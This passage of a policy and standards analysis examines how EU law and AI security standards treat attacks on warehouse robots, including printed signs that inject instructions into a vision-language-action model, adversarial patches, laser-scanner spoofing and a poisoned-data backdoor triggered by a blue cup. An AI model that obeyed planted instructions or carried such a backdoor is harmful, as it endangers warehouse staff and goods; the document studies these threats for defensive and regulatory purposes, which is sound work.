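Hiding a person from a scanner should be harder than adding a false wall, because the attacker has to suppress or mask real echoes from the right direction while both the person and the robot are moving. The spoofing experiments described earlier used navigation scanners and mostly added false walls, so they are weak evidence about whether certified safety scanners are vulnerable. A laboratory could settle the question for a particular scanner by trying to hide a test object from it with timed pulses.

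Repeated false stops can also cause harm indirectly. BSI's *Safety of machinery*, the British edition of the report that IEC TS 63074 replaced, gives the example of an attack on a machine's availability that ends with a safety function being bypassed. Warehouse staff who have restarted a robot 20 times in one shift may well be tempted to shrink its protective zone or switch off the scanner.

### Damage when nobody is near

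The separate stop protects people inside the scanner's zone. A deceived robot could still knock over a shelf, drop a container of solvent or park in front of a fire exit when nobody is within 3.5 metres. Some of these actions could injure people later or further away. The stop also doesn't prevent theft, such as when a sign causes the robot to put a crate on the wrong lorry.

Safety standards cover some of this. An installer who follows ISO 10218 must assess the risks of the whole application, including what the robot handles, and could fence off the solvent or prevent the robot from carrying it. But IEC TS 63074 excludes security threats that don't affect safety, and refers readers to IEC 62443 for effects on productivity and quality. So if a robot follows instructions on a sign and damages stock without endangering anyone, the relevant standard is IEC 62443, whose tests hardly cover signs.

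### Robots that fall when they stop

The argument for a separate stop assumes that a robot is safe once it stops. This is true of the example robot, which stands on wheels. A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting the power may make it fall.

A humanoid can fall when its power is cut, so a person near one 1.7 metres tall would need roughly that much extra distance to be out of reach. Faking an obstacle also becomes a more serious attack, because a false signal that only delays a wheeled robot could make a humanoid fall on somebody. The maker can have the humanoid crouch or step to a stable position before the power is cut. But then the balance software has to work during the stop, and the safety function is no longer simple or fully separate from the rest of the robot.

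The existing standards don't cover this problem. BSI explains that ISO 3691-4 excludes industrial robots that must actively balance, that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility and that ISO 13482 doesn't apply in industrial settings. ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover industrial robots that must actively balance to move, whether on legs, on wheels or by other means.

ISO 25785-1 is still a draft in December 2026. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a parts maker in the working group. That would put publication in mid-2028. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under review, and in September Le Fil Robotique reported that it had no publication date. Until it is published, the maker of a humanoid for factories has to use standards written for other machines to argue that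 its robot is safe.

In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, while fewer addressed cybersecurity or standards.

### When the safety function is itself a learned model

A separate safety stop loses much of its advantage if it also relies on a learned model. Makers have reason to use one because a basic safety scanner measures distances in a single flat plane, often near the floor, and cannot tell a person from a pallet. A camera with a learned person detector could let the robot drive close to pallets and stop only for people. It could also spot someone leaning over a table above the scanner's beam. But an adversarial pattern might hide a person from both the robot's vision-language-action (VLA) model and the safety function, especially if the two use similar models.

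ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, distinguishes between AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2024). The example robot's scanner is the conventional kind. The report describes risk factors and available methods, but a maker can't be certified against it because a technical report doesn't set requirements.

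Its planned successor, the TS 22440 series, could go further. According to BSI, the scope of one part includes "general considerations on how security threats can affect safety of an AI system". This would at least put the subject in a document that safety engineers read, although general considerations don't provide a test that a system can pass or fail. Part 2 is to give guidance and Part 3 examples. Part 3 was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

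Certification companies such as Intertek already offer to validate safety functions that perception and decision software influence. The problems Intertek describes include misclassified people and objects, unexpected interactions between perception and control, and models that change after deployment, but not deliberate deception. UL 3300, a North American product safety standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots, emphasizes fire, electric shock and injuries from moving robots. A UL 3300 certificate isn't evidence that a robot resists misleading signs or patterns unless the test report describes such trials.

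Even without an attacker, it is difficult to show that a learned person detector meets PL d. To demonstrate by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the detector fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, a maker would need about three million hours of representative operation without a dangerous failure. Running day and night, one robot would take more than 340 years to accumulate those hours, and a fleet of 1,000 would take about four months. The testing would still only measure how the detector handles scenes that nobody designed to fool it.

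## What does EU law require of a robot's perception and decision software?

Three EU laws apply or will soon apply to the example robot's cameras and its vision-language-action model (VLA). The Machinery Regulation deals with injuries, the Cyber Resilience Act with the security of connected products, and the AI Act mainly with AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk. Only the AI Act's requirements explicitly mention attacks that mislead a learned model, but since July 2026 most of that act no longer applies directly to machinery.

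Under all three laws, the maker puts a CE marking on the product to declare that it meets the requirements. Makers often need no outside assessment to do this, so a robot can comply with EU law without any certificate.

### Malicious attempts by third parties

The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers the example robot but not an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner, because it excludes household appliances that fall under EU rules for radio or low-voltage equipment. Annex III lists its health and safety requirements for machines.

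Point 1.2.1 of that annex comes closest to covering attacks on perception. It requires control systems to withstand external influences, "including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. Light and the sheet of paper taped to shelf 14 are both external influences. The VLA chooses the robot's movements, so a maker could hardly claim it isn't part of the control system. Such attacks are foreseeable, since researchers have published many of them and the robot handles parcels from strangers every day.

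The requirement only concerns hazardous situations, so it doesn't cover a sign that makes the robot send a crate to the wrong lorry. The maker can also argue that deceiving the VLA creates no hazardous situation, because the separate safety scanner still stops the robot. This argument is fair if the scanner is independent of the model and the robot can't hurt anyone in some other way.

The maker of a robot that relies on its cameras to avoid people would need a different argument. It could plausibly say that no complete defence against adversarial patches exists, because blurring and compressing the images barely weakened the patches that Wang and colleagues tested in simulation. Under Annex III, if the state of the art does not allow a machine to meet an objective fully, its design must come as close as possible. The maker would therefore still have to use whatever partial defences help.

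Annex III explicitly mentions malicious attempts, and the preamble cannot override it. The preamble does contain a weaker excuse for ignoring sabotage. According to it, machines break the rules only under conditions of use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and sabotage isn't lawful. But similar sentences appear in other EU product laws, and the same preamble also calls for proportionate measures against malicious third parties.

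### Does "corruption" include a misleading scene?

Point 1.1.9 of Annex III has the title "Protection against corruption". Its main requirements are:

- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- Safety-critical software and data need adequate protection against accidental or intentional corruption, and so does hardware that transmits signals or data for access to that software.
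- The machine must collect evidence of interventions in its software and of changes to the software or its configuration.

The regulation doesn't define "corruption", but it protects hardware, software and data from it. An intruder who replaces a safety-critical model's weights or forges a camera frame on its way to that model corrupts data in the ordinary sense. Somebody who sticks a patch on a crate to mislead the model leaves the data intact, so the natural reading is that corruption covers altered data and software but not a misleading scene.

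The first requirement could support a broader reading, because it also covers a remote device that "communicates with" the machine. A phone that plays a spoken order to the robot, or a device that fires false echoes at its laser scanner, arguably does so. This reading would not cover the same order printed on a sheet of paper, because paper is not a device. The lawmakers probably meant data connections.

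Poisoned training recordings are harder to classify under the law. They are clearly corrupted data, but the tampering happens before the machine exists. A careful maker that used recordings to train a safety function would count them among the data the machine's safety depends on.

For injuries, the narrow meaning of "corruption" matters less than it might seem, because point 1.2.1 covers malicious attempts without using the word.

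### EN 50742 and its two routes

CENELEC has written a standard, EN 50742, that spells out what these two points require. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), CENELEC aimed to publish it in October 2026 and hoped it would be cited in the Official Journal before January 2027. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reports that the final draft was out for its final vote on 5 October. By early December, there was no public confirmation that it had passed. Following the standard creates no presumption of conformity until it is cited in the Official Journal.

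A maker can follow either of two routes:

- **Approach A** is for makers that don't use IEC 62443. They analyse the threats to their machine, building on the ordinary risk assessment for machine safety, and then apply the protective measures in EN 50742 itself.
- **Approach B** is for makers that already work with IEC 62443. They apply its parts on development, systems and components.

Under Approach A, each safety function gets a safety-related security level (SRSL) from 0 to 3. The maker rates how exposed the machine is, how capable an attacker is likely to be and how much time would be available for an attack. These ratings combine into an attack potential, which determines the level. SRSL 0 is for completely isolated networks, and SRSL 3 is for a significant or critical attack potential. These levels are separate from the security levels on the KUKA and Techman certificates.

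IBF Solutions describes closing unused ports, authenticating users, signing software and logging changes, which are all familiar measures from IEC 62443. CENELEC's December 2025 draft covers hardware that can transmit signals or data, which would include a camera and its cable if they affect safety. But it describes attackers as exploiting vulnerabilities "via communication with the machine", and its two worked examples are a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane. An assessor who followed the draft closely would have little reason to test how a robot responds to a misleading sign.

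The draft also excludes external systems, though it covers the machine's interfaces to them. For the example robot, it would apply to the wireless link but not to the fleet server at the other end.

One of the draft's premises is that "Vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards." This makes sense for a conventional machine, because the maker has already listed the moving parts and an attacker can only defeat the protection against them. It is less convincing for a VLA that can carry out instructions its maker never tried. If a sign causes the robot to put a container of solvent on a heater, the resulting hazard may not be on the maker's list.

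EN 50742 could weaken the protection against deceptive scenes. CENELEC's summary of the draft lists two parts of point 1.2.1 that the standard should address, including the part on malicious attempts. If the Commission cites the standard for that part without restrictions, a maker could get a presumption of conformity without considering misleading signs. The Commission could prevent this by restricting the citation, as it did for EN 18031, the radio equipment standard.

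Some certificates can also create a presumption of conformity with points 1.1.9 and 1.2.1, but only if they come from a European cybersecurity certification scheme whose reference is in the Official Journal. The IEC 62443 certificates that KUKA and Techman hold don't come from such a scheme, so they don't create the presumption by themselves, though they may be useful evidence under Approach B.

### Which safety systems need an outside assessor?

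Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the products that need more than the maker's own assessment. Ordinary robots aren't on it, so the maker of the example robot can assess it without outside review, even if it follows no harmonised standard. But a notified body may have to assess parts of the robot.

| Part of the robot | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| VLA that only moves crates | The maker |
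| Conventional safety scanner that detects people | The scanner's maker, if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Safety function with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning | Always a notified body |

An outside assessor is most likely to ask about hostile laser pulses when assessing the laser scanner, and point 1.2.1 gives good reason to ask what happens when someone sends it false echoes. The European Commission confirmed in April 2026 that the new cybersecurity requirements may make a notified body necessary where manufacturers don't fully apply harmonised standards. If a product already has a certificate under the old directive, the notified body can issue a supplementary certificate covering only the new points.

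It is unclear whether the third row includes a person detector that learned from examples in the factory and never changes afterwards. "Self-evolving" suggests a system that keeps learning in use. The preamble excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen detector no longer learns, but it wasn't programmed in the usual sense, so it fits neither description well.

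The reasons for requiring an outside assessor also support requiring one for a frozen model, which no longer learns. The preamble mentions dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a frozen model depends on its training data and is as opaque as one that keeps learning. The Commission is preparing a guide with a section on AI, but it won't be binding.

The same doubt affects a requirement that could protect against redirection attacks. Under point 1.2.1, control systems with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must not make a machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A robot that obeys the sheet on shelf 14 arguably does act beyond it. If the rule covers frozen models, an assessor has a fairly concrete question to ask about the VLA. But the maker defines the task, and a definition as broad as "carry out instructions in the warehouse" would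 leave the rule with little effect.

Industry associations asked the Commission to postpone outside assessment of AI safety systems until at least 24 months after the guide settled the topic. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) strongly opposed this.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products with a data connection, from baby monitors to factory robots. The Machinery Regulation is confined to safety, but the Act can also apply to security failures that endanger no one, such as one that makes a robot load the wrong crate onto a lorry. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027.

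None of the act's security requirements mentions cameras or learned models, but several could apply to them. A product must

- have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when the maker puts it on the market;
- protect data, commands and programs against manipulation that the user hasn't authorised;
- limit its attack surfaces, including external interfaces;
- reduce the impact of incidents.

The first requirement may be the most demanding. The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and calls it exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively in practical conditions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) that follows instructions on notes left on shelves has a susceptibility in the ordinary sense of the word, and anyone who can place a printed note there can exploit it.

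If authorities applied this strictly, they would have to keep many robots with today's VLAs off the market, which they are unlikely to do. The act allows a milder reading because the detailed requirements apply "where applicable" and on the basis of the maker's risk assessment. On that reading, a maker must consider published attacks, use the defences that work and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. A maker that left the cameras out of its risk assessment would still be in breach.

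The requirement on commands fits less well. A printed sign leaves the fleet server's order intact in the robot's memory but adds a competing order, which the model weights too heavily. "Manipulation" could be read to include this, but the requirement mentions manipulation alongside modification and concerns the integrity of data, so it is easier to apply to a forged message.

### Would a maker have to report a misleading sign?

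Makers have had reporting duties since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines. A maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, for which the final report is due within a month.

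The duties also cover products that were already on the market. If criminals used a flaw like UniPwn to take over robots in Europe, the maker would clearly have to report it. It is less certain whether the maker would have to report an attack that used a misleading sign. If a VLA's tendency to follow printed instructions counts as a vulnerability, a saboteur who misdirects a robot with a sign is actively exploiting it.

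Makers will probably file few such reports. The duty to report depends on reliable evidence of a malicious act, and an attack through what the robot sees rarely leaves any. A maker that keeps no camera recordings may never find out about the sign.

### Can the maker declare the robot secure?

An ordinary robot falls into the Cyber Resilience Act's default category, so its maker can assess compliance itself. The act sets stricter assessment rules for products it lists as important or critical, such as firewalls and smart meter gateways. The Commission's 2022 proposal had put robot controllers and robot sensing components in the stricter class of important products, but the final law dropped them. A robot also doesn't become an important product just because it contains an important product, such as an operating system.

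A home robot that its maker sells for patrolling the house may count as an important product, because the list of such products includes smart home devices with security functions, such as security cameras. The maker could then carry out its own assessment of the robot only if it fully applied a harmonised standard or an accepted equivalent.

The maker of an ordinary robot can still choose to have a notified body examine the robot's design or the maker's quality system, or to obtain a certificate from a suitable European scheme. Buyers who want independent evidence must ask for it, because the CE marking looks the same with or without an outside assessment.

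The standards for the act are not yet finished. In August 2026 the Cypriot standards body, CYS, listed two general standards, on vocabulary and risk management, as open for a final vote until 9 October. Product-specific drafts on the same list cover routers, switches and firewalls. The draft amendment to IEC 62443-4-2 is meant to serve the same purpose for industrial equipment.

### Two cybersecurity laws eleven months apart

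Makers of machinery have to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on protection against corruption from January 2027 and the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements from December of that year. In January 2026, industry groups asked for a single date for both in the *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), published by CECIMO, the European machine tool association. They argued that the Machinery Regulation's rules were unclear, that the standards would arrive too late and that companies would have to go through the compliance process twice.

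The accompanying paper, CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), includes a cost estimate whose items add up to about €1.33 million, including €1.2 million for six full-time staff over two years. The groups put the extra cost of duplicated requirements at €5 million for certain manufacturers. These are the industry's own figures, and some of the work, such as analysing risks, would be necessary under either law alone.

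The unions opposed this delay too, and the European Commission said in April that it foresaw none.

### The attacks that the AI Act names

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Its security paragraph requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. A sign designed to make a VLA take the wrong crate fits that definition, although the article doesn't use the term "prompt injection".

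Article 15 names the attacks and requires a defence, so it does better on the first two of the four questions for judging a scheme than any of the standards discussed so far. It leaves the test and the pass mark to standards. Whether an outside body checks the result depends on the kind of AI system.

Article 15 also applies only to high-risk systems. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component, or is itself a product, covered by one of the laws listed in the AI Act's Annex I, and that law requires an outside assessment of the product.

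A learned person detector in the example robot would probably meet both conditions, provided that it counts as self-evolving. The VLA would probably not meet the second, even if it met the first. Lawmakers recently adjusted the first condition, as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so that AI that serves only convenience or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A VLA that drives a heavy robot among people could well be dangerous when it fails, so it may meet the first condition. But a robot that isn't in the Machinery Regulation's Annex I needs no outside assessment, so its VLA isn't high-risk on this route.

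If a robot has both a VLA and a learned person detector, a notified body must assess the detector. The Machinery Regulation limits that assessment to the learned safety system. This is a good reason to think that the VLA does not need outside assessment, though someone could argue that including the detector means the whole product needs it.

### How Regulation 2026/1744 changed this

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, but mostly not to products under the laws in Section B, such as vehicles and aircraft.

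For AI systems that are high-risk because of their role in machinery, the following no longer apply directly:

- the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, including risk management, training data, human oversight and Article 15 itself;
- the duties of the companies that supply and use the system;
- the AI Act's own rules on conformity assessment, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

The rule that decides whether such a system is high-risk still applies, as do the act's closing articles, which mostly amend other laws, and a new article that lets EU countries allow real-world trials.

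The Commission must fill the gap by adding health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. It must do this through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers from the Parliament and the Council. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the "relevant requirements" of Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, along with those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

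The Commission must act, but it can decide which requirements are relevant to machines and how to word them. The law also requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, so leaving out data poisoning and adversarial examples would be hard to justify. The Commission may separately change the list of machines that need an outside assessment. It doesn't have to add robots controlled by learned models, but doing so could make far more VLAs high-risk.

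Even without the move, Article 15 would not have applied to a robot's person detector before 2 August 2028, because the same regulation postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products to that date.

Once the Official Journal cites the standards written for the AI Act, makers can rely on them until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards. The draft standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, could become one of the cited standards. Makers still have to assess the risks in the meantime. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to avoid liability by using current technical standards and also considering the state of science and technology, and the published experiments with patches and signs are part of that state.

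### Was the move a good idea?

The overlap between the AI Act and existing product laws was the main dispute in the final negotiations on 7 May, according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

The main argument for the move is that it avoids double assessment. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, gives the example of a company that makes both a safety component with AI and the machine around it. The company should no longer need to have the component assessed under the AI Act and the whole machine assessed under the Machinery Regulation. Engineers would also have one set of requirements, which the Commission can adapt to machines. The AI Act's articles can't go into much detail about scanners or stopping distances because they also have to cover products as different as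 recruitment software and medical devices.

The AI Act already provided for combining the assessments, which weakens the argument. For products in Section A, the maker follows the procedure in the product law, and the assessor checks the AI requirements as part of it. Some duplication would have remained, because makers would have had to reconcile two legal texts and assessors would have needed an extra designation for AI. Better guidance might have dealt with much of this without moving machinery out of Section A.

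The move's effect depends on delegated acts that don't exist yet, as EUROGIP also points out. Those acts seem likely to leave out the AI Act's duties for organisations that use high-risk AI, such as monitoring how it works, because the Commission isn't required to reflect the article that contains them. The Machinery Regulation mainly addresses makers, importers and distributors. A warehouse operator is in the best position to notice strange signs on its shelves, but it may have no duty under either law to look for them.

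The move probably changes nothing for the example robot's VLA. The delegated acts will cover only AI that the AI Act classes as high-risk, which probably never included a VLA that moves crates while a separate safety scanner supervises it. The larger gap is that whether Article 15 applies depends on an AI system's role in safety, even though an attacker may only want to steal or destroy goods.

### Other routes to Article 15

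The example robot has a wireless link, so it falls under the Radio Equipment Directive, which is still in Section A. In principle, this could make Article 15 apply again. But the directive lets makers assess health and safety risks themselves, and requires a notified body only in some cases involving matters such as radio spectrum or network security. According to the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, an outside assessment "solely due to risks other than risks to health and safety" no longer counts towards making a product's AI high-risk. The directive therefore almost certainly doesn't make Article 15 apply to the example robot, or to robot vacuums, even though the move of machinery to Section B doesn't affect the vacuums.

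Annex III of the AI Act (not the Machinery Regulation's Annex III) lists uses that make an AI system high-risk whatever product it is in. They include identifying people remotely by their faces and evaluating workers' performance. If the example robot's cameras and software also rated how fast the warehouse staff worked, the rating system would probably be high-risk, and Article 15 would apply to it directly from 2 December 2027.

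That wouldn't necessarily make the requirements apply to the VLA, the model that moves the arm. If a separate program rates the staff, the maker has to protect that program against adversarial inputs but can leave the VLA as it is. The two jobs are harder to separate if one model does both. For most listed uses, the maker does its own assessment of the system.

A high-risk AI system can meet the security requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act through the Cyber Resilience Act. The product and the maker's processes must satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, and the declaration of conformity must show that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 repeats this link in the AI Act itself. This route reduces paperwork but doesn't lower the required level of protection, and accuracy and robustness remain separate requirements.

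The preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act says that the risk assessment for products that are high-risk AI systems should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. This is the clearest sign that lawmakers regard attacks on a model as a cybersecurity matter. But the maker of a robot that isn't high-risk AI could argue that it isn't expected to consider these attacks.

### The example robot in March 2027 and January 2028

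Whether the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act apply depends on when each individual robot first goes on the market, so two identical robots can face different rules. For the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, the date that matters is when the first unit of a robot model went on the market. If the maker lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same robot model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A maker that retrains its AI models every few weeks may not keep that advantage for long.

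Updates can also bring an older robot under newer rules. A robot sold in March 2027 comes fully under the Cyber Resilience Act if a later change counts as a substantial modification, such as a new AI model that gives the robot a purpose its maker hadn't originally assessed. An ordinary security update normally doesn't count.

| Rule | Robot sold in March 2027 | Same model sold in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
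| Machinery Regulation, including malicious attempts | Applies; the maker assesses the robot | Same |
| Outside assessment of a learned safety function | Required if it is "self-evolving" | Same |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Applies | Applies |
| Cyber Resilience Act, security requirements | Apply only after a substantial modification on or after 11 December 2027 | Apply; the maker can assess the robot |
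| AI Act Article 15, for the VLA that moves crates | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| AI Act Article 15, for software that rates staff | Does not apply yet | Applies if the design has changed significantly since 2 December 2027 |
| New AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation | Do not apply yet | Due by 2 August 2028, for high-risk AI only |

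## Do the new security standards for AI systems reach robots?

The AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to defend them against data poisoning and adversarial examples, but leaves the tests to standards. A draft European standard, prEN 18282, is meant to supply those tests. ETSI has already published a standard on AI security, EN 304 223. ISO and IEC have issued ISO/IEC 27090, which describes threats to AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its work with AI.

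All four are general enough to apply to the example robot's vision-language-action model (VLA), but none is specific to robots. The table shows how the four questions for judging a scheme apply to one attack, a printed instruction like the one taped to shelf 14.

| Standard | Names the attack? | Requires a defence? | Test with a pass mark? | Outside check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Only in its introduction | Yes, in general terms | A test, but no pass mark | Recommended |
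| prEN 18282 (draft) | Yes | Yes, where appropriate | Adversarial tests and acceptance criteria | Depends on the law that applies |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Yes | No, it is guidance | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | No specific defence | No | Yes, of the organisation |

### A duty to withstand attacks

EN 304 223 is only 16 pages long. It builds on a British government code of practice and on guidelines from British and American cybersecurity agencies, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the British technology trade association techUK. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026) dates its adoption to 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw anything that conflicted with it.

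Its 13 principles follow an AI system through five phases:

- **Design:** staff training, security as a design goal, threat modelling and human oversight.
- **Development:** inventories, infrastructure, suppliers, documentation and testing.
- **Deployment:** information for users.
- **Maintenance:** updates and monitoring.
- **End of life:** disposal of data and models.

One mandatory ETSI provision, which goes further than anything in IEC 62443 or EN 303 645, requires developers and operators to design AI systems "to withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". An adversarial attack here means an attempt to manipulate an AI model with specially crafted inputs. A printed patch qualifies, and so does the sheet of paper, because somebody worded it to influence the model. ETSI also classes data poisoning as an adversarial attack, so the requirement covers tampered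 demonstrations too.

Some sensor spoofing may fall outside the duty, because EN 304 223's definition of an adversarial attack covers only attacks on AI models. A mobile robot's positioning software can line up laser scans by geometry, without a learned model. The maker could then argue that faking walls in the laser scans isn't an adversarial attack, even though it would send the robot to the wrong place.

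An assessor can't take "withstand" literally either, since no known defence stops every patch or sign. ETSI accepts elsewhere in the standard that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. It also lets operators consider cost and their company's risk tolerance when they choose controls. But it sets no threshold, so a robot that obeys a misleading sign in 1 trial out of 100 and one that obeys it in 30 could both conform.

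The provisions on threat modelling are weaker. Makers must analyse the threats to their systems, but ETSI only recommends that they include attacks specific to AI. Its three examples are data poisoning and two techniques for extracting information about the training data, and none involves putting something in front of a camera.

For a fuller list of attacks, ETSI refers readers to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), a report by the US standards agency NIST. This taxonomy gives engineers shared names for attacks and possible defences. In its terms, a patch that makes a robot err is an "evasion" attack. Shared names help a buyer and a laboratory agree on what to test, but the taxonomy sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a robot against it.

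### A robot that doesn't need to take orders from signs

The introduction to ETSI EN 304 223 lists indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker can place instructions on a web page or a sign, among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. None of the standard's provisions uses the term.

A less obvious but possibly more useful provision requires developers to manage the risks of models with "superfluous functionalities" that make the system less secure. ETSI's example is a model that can process several kinds of input when the system needs only one.

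The example robot has to read shelf numbers, but it doesn't need to take orders from text in the warehouse, because its jobs come from the fleet server. An assessor could therefore treat the VLA's tendency to follow written instructions as a superfluous function and ask what the maker has done about it. The maker might have a separate program read the shelf numbers and mask all other text before the pictures reach the VLA. Masking was one of the defences that worked in the experiments by Samarakoon and colleagues, and this version would still let the robot find shelf 14.

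Another mandatory provision requires the developer to tell the organisation that runs the system about any threats the developer can't resolve. That organisation must then tell its users. For example, a maker that knows its robot sometimes obeys printed notes should tell the warehouse operator, who can tell staff to watch for strange notes.

### Records, fingerprints and logs

EN 304 223 uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The difference matters a good deal for a VLA.

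| Subject | Mandatory | Only recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Document where public data came from, how the developer obtained it and how the model uses it | Record at least the source and the date |
| Model files | Publish cryptographic hashes of model components supplied to others | |
| Testing | Test before release and again before deployment | Use independent testers; retest after a major update |
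| Monitoring | Log what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour |

Suppose the maker of the example robot downloads a VLA and trains it further on public recordings. ETSI explains that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so the records serve mainly to trace the damage. If a laboratory that contributed to the Open X-Embodiment collection reported that somebody had tampered with its recordings, the maker could work out which of its robots had learned from them.

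ETSI gives a web page address as its example of a source, which suits text collected from the internet. A maker tracing poisoned robot demonstrations would also want to know which robot made each recording, who operated it and what objects were in view. The objects matter because the trigger in the experiment by Huang and colleagues was an ordinary blue cup.

The maker's own records don't cover how somebody else trained the model it downloaded. ETSI requires the maker to assess the risks of such outside components and to re-run evaluations on any released model it plans to use. Repeating the evaluations would catch a model that performs badly, but it could easily miss a backdoor. The backdoor that Huang and colleagues put in a robot arm was triggered by a blue cup. With no cup in view, the arm did its job almost as well as one trained only on clean data, so an evaluator who tested it without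 a blue cup would have had no reason to suspect it.

The provision on hashes needs no adaptation for robots. The warehouse operator can use these digital fingerprints to check that the weights on the robot are the ones the maker released. As with the integrity checks in IEC 62443, a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the released weights were free of hidden behaviour.

Monitoring could catch some attacks that happen in front of the cameras. If the fleet server sent the robot to the packing table and the robot drove to the loading bay, comparing the server's log with the robot's would reveal the discrepancy. But ETSI only recommends analysing the logs, and it doesn't ask for them to include camera pictures. Without pictures, an investigator would know that the robot went to the wrong place but probably not that it went there because of a sign. Log analysis is also too slow to prevent a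 collision.

### Lighting, distance and stopping

A maker could satisfy ETSI's testing provisions while hardly using a robot. An engineer could load altered pictures into the VLA on an office computer, record the outputs and file a report. These tests might find serious weaknesses, but they wouldn't show whether the robot can read a sign from five metres away in a dim aisle while it is moving.

Tests with pictures can exaggerate or understate the danger. Simulated results exaggerated it for all three attacks that *AttackVLA* repeated on a real arm. Picture tests can understate it because a robot that drives past a sign photographs it many times, from different angles, and one misreading may be enough for an attack to succeed.

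EN 304 223 has no provisions on light, viewing angle or distance. It also does not mention laser scanners, so a laboratory that wanted to test a robot with false echoes would have to choose the equipment, range and timing itself. Two competent laboratories could choose different conditions and reach opposite conclusions about the same robot.

ETSI also sets no time or distance within which a robot must stop. It requires AI systems to withstand failure, and it recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state". For software on a server, that might mean reloading yesterday's backup, but a robot driving towards somebody at 1.5 metres per second has to come to a standstill before it reaches them. An assessor would have to take the stopping limits from ISO 10218 and the other robot safety standards.

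ETSI wrote EN 304 223 for every kind of AI system, including chatbots, so it can't cover physical matters such as braking distances in much detail. ETSI could reasonably leave those details to a companion document for robots, much as road vehicles have ISO/PAS 8800. But the companion it announced with the standard, TR 104 159, applies the principles to generative AI, with a focus on deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright.

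Two other ETSI documents deal with assessment. TS 104 216 is meant to explain how to check a system against EN 304 223 and could in principle supply the missing pass criteria, but in January 2026 techUK described it as still in development. TS 104 008, which came out that month, sets out a method for automated, continuing assessment of AI systems that change through updates and retraining. ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for such systems.

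That argument applies to a robot that receives a new model every few weeks. Software could run a fixed set of test pictures through each new model overnight, but people would still have to put up signs in a warehouse for each round of physical trials. A maker would be tempted to skip those trials.

### The European draft prEN 18282

CEN and CENELEC's draft *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) comes closer to a proper test than EN 304 223 does. It is written to support the security paragraph of the AI Act's Article 15, and is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure adequately achieves its goal. If the finished standard includes them, assessors will have criteria that EN 304 223 lacks.

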